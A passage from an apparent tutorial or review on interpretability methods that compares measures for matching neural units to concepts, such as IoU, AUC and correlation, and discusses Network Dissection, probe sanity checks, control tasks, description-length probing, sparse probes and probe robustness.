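(In the last row, $p$ is the share in a cell and the other two terms are the totals of its row and column. The precision-recall area treats the unit as the truth and the label as the prediction. With yes-or-no labels the curve has only two steps, so the area is precision times recall, plus $1-\text{recall}$ times the share of inputs on which the unit is active.)

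The rare hypothesis scores better on AUC, precision and the mean activation difference, while the common one does better on the other measures, usually by a wide margin. The difference in accuracy is very small, however, and even a unit that is never active would have an accuracy of 0.999 for the rare hypothesis.

Suppose there are 100,000 inputs. The common hypothesis is true on 5,000 of them, and the unit is active on 3,000 of those and on 2,000 other inputs. The rare hypothesis is true on 100 inputs, and the unit is active on 90 of those and on 4,910 others. AUC divides these 4,910 false positives by the 99,900 inputs on which the rare hypothesis is false, which gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. Recall and IoU instead compare them with the 90 inputs where the unit is active and the hypothesis is true.

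More generally, let $\beta$ be the base rate, $t$ the share of the hypothesis's cases on which the unit is active, and $f$ the share of all other inputs on which it is active. AUC is then $\tfrac12(1+t-f)$, which doesn't contain $\beta$. Recall does:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\beta t}{\beta t+(1-\beta)f}$$

In the rare example, $t$ is 0.9 and $f$ is about 0.049. If both stayed fixed, recall would rise from 0.018 to 0.49 in a dataset where the hypothesis was true 5% of the time, and to 0.95 where it was true 50% of the time. AUC would be 0.93 in all three cases.

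Correlation depends on the base rate in a similar way. For a yes-or-no hypothesis,

$$r=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_0}{\sigma_a}\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the mean activations with and without the hypothesis, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of all the activations. The difference in means is larger for the rare hypothesis, but the square root is only 0.03, compared with 0.22 for the common one.

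If the claim is that the unit detects the rare thing, low IoU and correlation are good grounds for rejecting it, since fewer than 2% of the unit's active inputs contain that thing. But the low scores don't show that the unit is unrelated to it. A polysemantic unit might respond to fifty unrelated things, each present on 0.1% of inputs, and never miss any of them. Its correlation with each one would be only 0.14. If the presence of one of these things is used to predict the unit's activity, precision is 1, because the unit is active whenever the thing is present, and recall is 0.02, because only 2% of the unit's active inputs contain it. These two numbers describe the situation much better than any single score, so it makes sense to report precision, recall and the base rate next to whichever summary score a study uses.

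If half the examples in a probing dataset are positive, correlation, IoU and F1 will all be far higher than on natural data. AUC will be about the same on both, as long as the positive and negative examples are each typical of those found naturally.

Researchers often rescale mutual information to lie between 0 and 1, and the result depends on which of several methods they use. Dividing by the uncertainty in the hypothesis gives similar scores for the common and rare hypotheses, 0.34 and 0.30, whereas dividing by the uncertainty in the unit gives 0.34 and 0.01. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, use normalised mutual information to match the neurons of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data, with medical diagnosis codes. They add a selectivity score, which divides a neuron's score for one code by the sum of its scores for all the codes. They note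 that selectivity depends on how many codes are in the set. A neuron equally informative about every code would have a selectivity of 1/24 with their 24 broad categories and 1/354 with their 354 narrow codes.

### Network Dissection step by step

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, applies IoU to pixels. For each unit in a convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same filters at every position of an image), it works as follows:

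1. Run the network on every image in Broden and record the unit's activation map, which is a coarse grid with one activation per position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. Each unit gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
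4. Count a pixel as active if its interpolated activation reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, add up the pixels that are both active and labelled over all the images, and divide by the total number that are active, labelled or both. This gives one IoU for the whole dataset, not an average over images. The sums skip images with no labels of the concept's type, because a photograph that nobody annotated for materials may still contain wood.
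6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is very low in absolute terms, though it can be well above chance. If a unit and an object each cover 0.5% of the pixels and are unrelated, their IoU is about 0.0025. They reach 0.04 when just under 8% of the unit's active pixels lie on the object, so calling the unit a "detector" overstates the match. Bau and colleagues chose the cut-off for comparing networks, and they report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

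The size of a concept also limits its score. IoU can't exceed the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger. With the unit active on 0.5% of pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them can never pass the cut-off, even if every active pixel lies inside it. The same is true of a concept that covers less than 0.02%. (These figures ignore the skipped images and the slight changes that interpolation makes to the active area.)

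To check the labels, crowd workers looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether the label described most of those regions. For the units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Because the workers saw only strong activations, this check measures only recall.

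### How the threshold shapes the result

The 0.5% threshold is a choice, and changing it can change a unit's label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) show that "brown" is the best label at loose thresholds for both a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses. Across a layer, loosening the threshold shifts labels from objects towards colours, textures and large regions, while tightening it below 0.5% makes the method miss some objects. They prefer the tight threshold because it brings out what is distinctive about each unit.

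*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) finds the same shift in 100 randomly chosen units and attributes it to neurons recognising different concepts at different levels of activation. It argues that a larger active area favouring larger concepts does not fully explain the shift, because a lower threshold also increases the overlap with small concepts.

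That argument seems incomplete, because the union grows as well. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. If a unit is active on 20% of the pixels, an unrelated colour would have an IoU of about 0.067 by chance. An object that covers 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.025, even if the unit is active on all of it, so the unrelated colour would outscore it. The colour would also pass the 0.04 cut-off, so passing it is weak evidence of a match at loose thresholds.

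*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes units of vision networks with the help of a model trained on images and captions, provides better evidence for the idea. Its check does not use IoU. For the most interpretable neurons in two layers, it shows random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The descriptions match the top 0.1% well, but images in the wider ranges tend to show quite different things that are only slightly related. Descriptions of colours fit the wider ranges better than descriptions of objects do. The comparison was made by eye on selected neurons, but it suggests that part of the shift is real and that a label based on the strongest activations may describe only those.

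Researchers can repeat the analysis at several thresholds. If the label changes, it depends on the threshold as much as on the unit.

### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues start their comparison of measures with a unit that responds to pets. The probing dataset has six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three. Four hypotheses score as follows (the correlations are added here):

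| Hypothesis | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Pet" has the same recall as "animal", which is too broad, and the same precision as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet", the correct hypothesis, although correlation is undefined for "animal" because that label is true of every image and so does not vary.

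They turn this into two checks that work for any measure. Both begin with a unit and its correct hypothesis, and then spoil the labels:

- The missing-labels check deletes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the hypothesis too narrow.
- The extra-labels check adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which makes the hypothesis too broad.

A sensible measure should give the spoiled labels a lower score. The researchers rescale every measure to run from 0 to 1 and count the units whose score drops by more than 0.001. They do this for real units in eight settings, covering image and language models, and for simulated units that match their hypothesis perfectly and are active on between half of the inputs and one in 10,000. A measure passes if more than 90% of units show the drop in both checks, for the real units and for the simulated ones.

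Of the 18 measures, five pass: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. For most of the 18 measures, the table gives the percentage of real units with a drop. The last column shows results from a separate test on units of known function, described below.

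| Measure | Missing labels, % | Extra labels, % | Known function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99 | 100 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99 | 99 | 0.87 |
| Precision-recall area, unit as truth | 96 | 99 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 94 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46 | 100 | 0.80 |
| AUC, unit as truth | 95 | 59 | 0.77 |
| AUC, hypothesis as truth | 53 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 70 | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | 60 | 99 | 0.70 |
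| Precision-recall area, hypothesis as truth | 99 | 96 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 99 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88 | 60 | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64 | 49 | 0.09 |

Percentages near 50 mean that the measure does no better than chance. Deleting half of the labels at random leaves precision the same on average, so the score rises for some units and falls for others.

Recall fails the extra-labels check because adding labels can never lower the score. Its denominator is the number of active inputs, which the labels don't affect, and extra labels can only add to the numerator.

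AUC has two versions, which are insensitive to opposite kinds of labelling error when a unit is rarely active. What Oikarinen and colleagues call AUC treats the unit as the truth and the label as the prediction. Their "inverse AUC" treats the hypothesis as the truth. Inverse AUC gave 0.93 and 0.79 in the example with two tables, whereas AUC gives 0.51 and 0.79 and so ranks the common hypothesis higher. If a unit is active on one input in 1,000 and the labels are perfect, adding an equal number of wrong labels mislabels only about 0.1% of the inactive inputs, so AUC falls by less than 0.001. Inverse AUC barely falls when correct labels are removed, because the unlabelled cases are a tiny share of the negatives.

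Accuracy has both problems because it never drops by more than the share of labels that changed. On the simulated units, all of these measures except recall do respond to extra labels when the unit is active on at least a tenth of the inputs. They fail when the unit is rarely active, which is normal for hidden units, especially sparse autoencoder features.

Spearman correlation replaces every value with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It is less robust than it sounds when the hypothesis is rare, because almost all of the ranks belong to inputs that barely activate the unit, and the order of those inputs is mostly noise.

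The checks have weaknesses. Nobody knows the correct hypothesis for hidden units, so the researchers used the one with the highest IoU, which may favour IoU. The pass marks are also averages. On the output units of a scene-recognition network, only 57% of units showed a drop in F1 and IoU when labels went missing. That could happen if the threshold made the units active on far fewer inputs than the hypothesis covers, because both measures then behave almost like precision. Real labelling mistakes also aren't random. When the researchers used actual categories instead of random changes, such as replacing a class with the next broader one, the same five measures still scored above 90%, although the share of units with a drop in AUC (unit as truth) rose from 17% to 52% in the extra-labels check.

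A measure can also pass and still be flawed. Cosine similarity passes, but adding 1 to every activation changes it drastically. In a network trained to recognise attributes of birds, this shift lowered the cosine's score on the test of known functions from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other measure unchanged. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so the constant is irrelevant to what a unit does. Correlation avoids this problem because it is the cosine computed after subtracting the mean from each list.

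### Oversampling strong activations

Many evaluations, including the simulation scores of Bills and colleagues, use top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the sample from the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and half at random. Correlation passes both checks on a uniform sample but fails the extra-labels check on a top-and-random sample.

The version that Oikarinen and colleagues tested uses 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Suppose a unit is active on 1% of inputs, and the hypothesis labels all of those plus another 1% on which the unit is inactive. The inputs with the strongest activations measure recall and can't include any of the wrongly labeled ones. The random inputs can, but 25 are usually too few, since the chance that at least one is wrongly labeled is about 22%. In the simulation, the score dropped in 23% of trials. For a unit active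 on one input in 10,000, it dropped in 0.1% of trials.

Researchers can remove the bias from oversampling if they know how likely each input was to enter the sample, by weighting each input by the inverse of that probability. Each random input then gets a very large weight, so the estimate will still be noisy unless the sample contains many random inputs.

### Units of known function

The last column of the table reports a more direct test of the measures. Oikarinen and colleagues took units whose function they knew, scored every unit against every hypothesis in a set, and measured how well the scores separated correct pairs from incorrect ones. They used the area under a precision-recall curve, this time computed over pairs. The area is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect pair, and close to 0 if the scores are random. Averaged over ten settings, it is 0.88 for correlation,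 0.77 for AUC and 0.09 for Spearman correlation.

Two of those settings show the effect of base rates especially clearly. Both use an image classifier with 1,000 output units, one for each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in which all classes are equally common. The first setting includes only these units and classes. Recall and the mean activation difference both score 0.999 and correlation scores 1.00, so the choice of measure hardly matters. The second setting adds broader categories and units for them. Recall falls to 0.08 and the mean activation difference to 0.19, while correlation stays high at 0.94. A unit for beagles has perfect recall for "beagle", "dog" and "animal" alike, so recall can't single out the right hypothesis once "dog" and "animal" are among the options.

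Most units in this test are output units, which predict an image class or the next token. The rest are units and probes trained to detect particular attributes. Training pushed all of them towards a labelled concept. This limits the test, because a hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things, or weakly to one thing and strongly to another, and a measure that works well on output units might not work on hidden ones. The researchers advise against relying too strongly on these results. The test also overstates how well measures that need a threshold perform, because it tunes the threshold on a sample of units with known answers, which hidden units don't have.

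### The case for AUC

AUC still has advantages. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, build a method called INVERT around the version that treats the hypothesis as truth. AUC needs no activation threshold, so the choice between "horse" and "brown" doesn't depend on a chosen percentage. It needs labels only for whole images, not outlines of objects. It is also equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test statistic, which is used to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another.

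Neither AUC nor correlation needs a threshold, but AUC uses only the order of the activations, which makes it robust to outliers. Suppose that a hypothesis is true on 10 inputs out of 100, and that a unit has activation 1 on nine of these, 100 on the tenth, and 0 everywhere else. The unit separates the two groups perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but its correlation with the hypothesis is only 0.33. AUC still needs one number per input, so INVERT has to reduce the map that a convolutional unit gives for each image, usually by averaging it. Ties can also matter. The usual definition of AUC gives half credit when an input where the hypothesis is true ties with one where it is false, while the formula in the paper gives none. A sparse autoencoder feature that is exactly 0 on most inputs would therefore score lower under the paper's formula if it is also 0 on some inputs where the hypothesis is true.

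Bykov and colleagues used output units to compare INVERT with Network Dissection. On three image classifiers, INVERT identified the correct class for 73% to 87% of the units and Network Dissection for 19% to 20%. This test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it compares regions, while these units give only one number for the whole image. Its masks also came from bounding boxes. Bykov and colleagues also tested two networks that label individual pixels, where both methods can work as intended. INVERT scored 98.8% and Network Dissection 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other. INVERT therefore appears to work on units that Network Dissection can't handle, and about equally well elsewhere.

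The paper reports that AUC favors narrow hypotheses. With no minimum on coverage, the best three-term formula for one unit is *recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck*, which covers 0.3% of images and has an AUC of 0.96. If the formula must cover at least 1% of images, the best one is roughly "public transport or motor vehicles, except cars", with an AUC of 0.82. INVERT lets the user set this minimum, which helps, but the minimum then partly determines the label, much as the activation threshold does in Network Dissection.

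In another experiment, it helped that AUC barely reacts to missing labels. INVERT had labelled unit 154 of an image classifier "African chameleon". The researchers suspected that some units respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the 50,000 in the dataset. The best label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. At that AUC, an average of about 500 other images still activate the unit more strongly than an image with added Chinese text does. That is ten times the number of positive examples, so IoU or correlation could look poor. But ImageNet already contained Chinese watermarks that nobody had labelled, so some of those 500 images may be correct detections.

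The same applies when a researcher generates positive examples and uses unlabelled inputs as negatives. *CoSy* (2024) tests descriptions of vision units on generated images, using AUC and the mean activation difference. Oikarinen and colleagues consider such measures suitable for these labels, but not sufficient by themselves.

The two versions of AUC fail in opposite directions, so Oikarinen and colleagues tried combining them with a harmonic mean, as F1 does with precision and recall. The combined score passes both checks on the simulated units. On the ImageNet units with broader categories included, it scores 0.90, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 for the two versions alone and 0.94 for correlation. In another network, it dropped for 89% of hidden units when labels were missing, just short of the pass mark. With complete labels, correlation remains the better default, and AUC is most useful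 as a second score when the labels have gaps or a few extreme activations dominate.

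## Testing groups of units with probes

Measures that score one unit at a time can miss a hypothesis that is easy to read from several units together. Suppose that four kinds of input are equally common and that two units respond to them as follows:

| Hypothesis | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Unit A's activation is the sum of the hypothesis value and an unrelated signal, and unit B's activation is the unrelated signal alone. A's correlation with the hypothesis is 0.24 and B's is zero, so a search through single units would probably discard both. But a probe on the two units can find the combination A minus B, which gives the hypothesis value exactly.

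A weighted sum of the units isn't always enough to predict whether a hypothesis is true. Suppose two units are each either 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is true when exactly one of them is 1 (the exclusive-or). Neither unit is then correlated with the hypothesis, and no weighted sum with a threshold gets more than three of the four cases right. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network with hidden layers, can get all four right. Much of the debate about probes is over whether to allow them this extra power.

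### Fitting a linear probe

With activations $x_i$, weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, a logistic regression gives the hypothesis this probability:

$$P(h=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the following quantity as small as possible over $n$ training examples:

$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(h_j\mid x_j)+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects a subset of the units. The L2 penalty, $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$, shrinks the weights but rarely makes them zero. Without a penalty, a probe on hundreds of units can fit chance patterns in a small training set.

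The score should therefore come from held-out data, which had no part in fitting the weights or choosing $\lambda$. By default, DeepBase uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and scores each part with a probe fitted on the other four. If the same words appear in both the training and held-out data, a probe can succeed by memorizing them. To prevent this, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026), which probes for relations between words such as synonymy, ensures that no word in the test pairs also occurs in the training pairs.

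A unit's weight in a probe can be a badly misleading measure of how well that unit alone matches the hypothesis. In the first example, the perfect probe gives B a weight as large as A's, with the opposite sign, although B alone carries no information about the hypothesis.

When two units carry the same signal, the penalty determines how the probe divides weight between them. Suppose the units are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The L2 penalty (ignoring $\lambda$) is 4 if one unit has all the weight and 2 if they share it equally, so the fit splits the weight and each unit looks half as important as it would alone. The L1 penalty is 2 either way, so tiny differences or the details of the fitting procedure determine which unit gets the weight.

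The scale of a unit's activations also affects its weight. If one unit's activations are ten times larger than another's, a tenth of the weight has the same effect and is penalized less. Diera and Scherp make the weights comparable in scale by rescaling the activations to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data.

### What a count of selected units means

Sellam and colleagues applied an L1 probe to a network that translates English into German. The network's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has two layers of 500 units. In one of these layers, the probe selected 372 units for verbs, 62 for coordinating conjunctions (words like "and" and "or"), and only 9 for punctuation such as the full stop.

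The counts suggest that a few units are enough to predict punctuation, while additional units keep improving the prediction of verbs. This is plausible because a full stop always looks the same, whereas verbs are thousands of different words. But the paper overstates the result when it says these units "detect" verbs, since some of the 372 may be like unit B, useful only for cancelling something in another unit. More than 9 units may also carry information about punctuation, because the L1 penalty drops units that repeat what the selected ones already provide.

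The counts also depend on the penalty and on how common each hypothesis is. Take a unit with standard deviation 1 whose correlation with the hypothesis is $r$, and let $\beta$ be the base rate. While all other weights are zero, the unit gets a non-zero weight only if

$$|r|\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}>\lambda$$

For a correlation of 0.2, the left side is 0.071 at a base rate of 15% and 0.034 at 3%. With $\lambda=0.05$, the probe would select the unit for the common hypothesis and ignore an equally well correlated unit for the rare one. Verbs are far more common than coordinating conjunctions, so this could explain some of the gap between 372 and 62. The count also depends on the cutoff below which a weight is treated as zero, because DeepBase by default fits its probes by gradient descent, which tends to leave small weights near zero instead of exactly at zero. A plot of the held-out score against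 the number of units allowed would be more informative than a single count.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

An MLP probe could score very well on part-of-speech tagging even if a layer's activations identified only the current word. With enough training data, it could memorise each word's usual part of speech, although the network had computed nothing about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising.

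Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at roughly the frequencies of the real tags, and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. The network can't have learned these tags in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

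They tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech tags. These are the results for its first recurrent layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
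| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A probe of rank 10 first reduces the activations to ten weighted sums. On the real tags, the large MLP beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points, and its score on random tags shows that it could have gained this by memorising. Dropout, which disables random parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to keep probes simple, didn't improve the MLP's selectivity here. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity and barely reduced accuracy.

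On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the trade-off is less clear. An MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was slightly negative, but it may have extracted real information that the bilinear probe could not. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP can be the right choice in such cases.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random network replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect in ELMo, where their linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is powerful or that word identity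 is very easy to read from the activations.

The random labels also have to preserve the shortcut that the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate a language model's states that lead to success from those that don't. Success rates vary by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The probes trained on real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC on one model and 0.263 on another, so position alone can't explain their scores.

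### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of holding probes back. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label $T$ and the activations $R$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\; H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains after making ideal use of the activations. $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the average error in bits of an actual probe $q$, which can't be smaller than $H(T\mid R)$. Every probe therefore underestimates the information the activations contain about the label, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information.

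Pimentel and colleagues also defend memorisation, because knowing a language partly means remembering its words. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Hewitt and Liang had reported that the MLP often mistook names such as "Environmental Systems" for plurals, and took this as a sign that powerful probes can be less faithful to the network. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, which is a reason to trust it more.

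As a baseline, they replaced each word's activations, which depend on the sentence, with a fixed vector for that word, and measured how much information was lost. They applied this to the language model BERT in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduce it to 0.23 bits and fixed vectors from a method called fastText reduce it to 0.39, so the sentence context adds only 0.16 bits of information. BERT improved on fastText for parts of speech in only five languages. It improved on fastText for grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty.

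In Turkish, the estimated gain for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's activations also determine which word is present. Sampling error aside, the researchers must have underestimated the information about parts of speech in BERT's activations by at least 0.13 bits. They had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, so the ideal probe in the argument is hard to approach in practice.

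Pimentel and colleagues also acknowledge that, under their theory, a perfect probe would give the same result for any network that preserves its input. If different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

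### Measuring how hard the labels are to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a problem of sending labels in as few bits as possible. Alice knows the activations and the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob, who knows only the activations. Sending a label to which a probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the message is shorter when the probe predicts the labels well. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey the probe.

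Their online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends a first block of labels without any predictions. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ blocks, with $m$ labels in the first block, the total length is

$$L=m\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block } s}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

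where $q_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it reads the activations $x_j$.

For example, a probe might be trained on each of two layers to predict the same 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first layer's probe guesses until it has been trained on 100 examples, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Its message takes 100 bits for those examples and 13 for the rest, or 113 in total. The second layer's probe guesses until it has been trained on 500 examples and then does equally well, so its message takes 507 bits. The final accuracy is the same, but the second message is more than four times as long.

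Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo with a large MLP. On the layer of word vectors below the recurrent layers, the MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code took 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of the ten probe settings tested on this layer, and description length in none. The variational code, a second version of the method, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes parts that add more bits than they save. On the first recurrent layer, it cut the MLP's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

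Description length fits the theory of Pimentel and colleagues, since mutual information limits how far any probe can compress the labels. It is also shorter when a probe learns quickly from the activations. However, the length depends on more than the activations. A different family of probes can change it, and with more training data, the part due to learning becomes a smaller share of the total. Comparisons are therefore safest when they use the same labels, data and family of probes.

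The two sides are partly answering different questions. Pimentel and colleagues are right to want the best probe for testing whether the activations contain the information at all, although they often will simply because the input contains it. A simple probe or a description length is more relevant for testing whether the network has put the information into a convenient form. Control tasks remain standard advice. For example, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy.

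### Limiting a probe to a few units

Limiting how many units a probe can use also keeps it simple. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train linear probes with at most $k$ non-zero weights and vary $k$. With $k=1$, the method finds the best single neuron. Testing every possible set quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows, since a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion sets of three. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues therefore first keep the neurons whose mean activation differs most between inputs that fit the hypothesis and inputs that don't. For small $k$, an optimisation algorithm then finds the provably best set among these neurons. For larger $k$, they repeatedly fit a probe and drop the neurons with the smallest weights.

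"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested more than 100 hypotheses on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, it found single neurons that seem to track the kind of text, such as French or Go code. In early layers, detecting a particular phrase often took several neurons. For example, three neurons are active on "social security" and mostly inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, but those phrases differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" from nearly everything else.

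A hypothesis can need several neurons even when each neuron responds to only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A one-neuron probe would do badly and a three-neuron probe well, as with "social security", which is spread over polysemantic neurons. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. Sparse probes can also miss important neurons that duplicate the selected ones.

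A probe's score depends on the choice of negative examples. One neuron reached an F1 above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers when the negatives were random non-title tokens. But titles made up less than half of all its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

### Ranking neurons

Many studies rank all the neurons in a layer by their importance for a hypothesis, then check the ranking by training a probe on only the top $k$. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a strong probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons.

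They separated the two by pairing each ranking with two probes. The first ranking used the weights of a linear probe. For the second, they repeatedly added the neuron that most improved a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow bell curves. The third used the differences between the mean activations for each label and needed no probe. They also included a random ranking and reversed versions of the first three rankings. They ran the tests on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT.

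In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one of the probes did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe often did so on parts of speech, where memorising common words helps a lot, and it was also less selective than the linear probe once it had enough neurons. With few neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

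A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to keep the probe fixed and include random and reversed orders. Even then, it shows which neurons help a probe, and these may not be the neurons that most affect the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov found that changing neurons ranked by mean differences usually affected the output most, although this ranking was rarely the best for probing.

### Do probes work on new data?

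A control task tests whether a probe can memorise, but a probe that passes can still rely on something that correlates with the hypothesis only in its training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as underspecification, meaning that many different probes fit the same data equally well but can disagree on other data. In a well-known case, recounted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes for whether a statement is true fail on simple negations. For example, a probe that tracked whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would correctly label "Paris is in France" as true, but would give the same label to "Paris is not in France".

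The most systematic recent test comes from Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a language model's answers are, and kept the amount of training data constant while making it less and less like the test data. In their score, 0 is chance and 1 is as good as knowing the quality of every answer. The table gives results for short answers by Llama 3.1 8B:

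| Training data | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability that the model gives to its own answer scores 0.57 without any training, and both probes score lower than that once their training data come from elsewhere. On long answers, the middle-layer probe's score falls from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers judge answers. When a language model judges them, the middle-layer probe keeps about two thirds of its score on short answers, even in the last row.

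Linear probes still work when Stacey and colleagues train and test them on each kind of data separately, so the activations still contain the information. But the relationship between the activations and the quality of the answer changes between datasets, and the direction that a probe learned on one is wrong for another.

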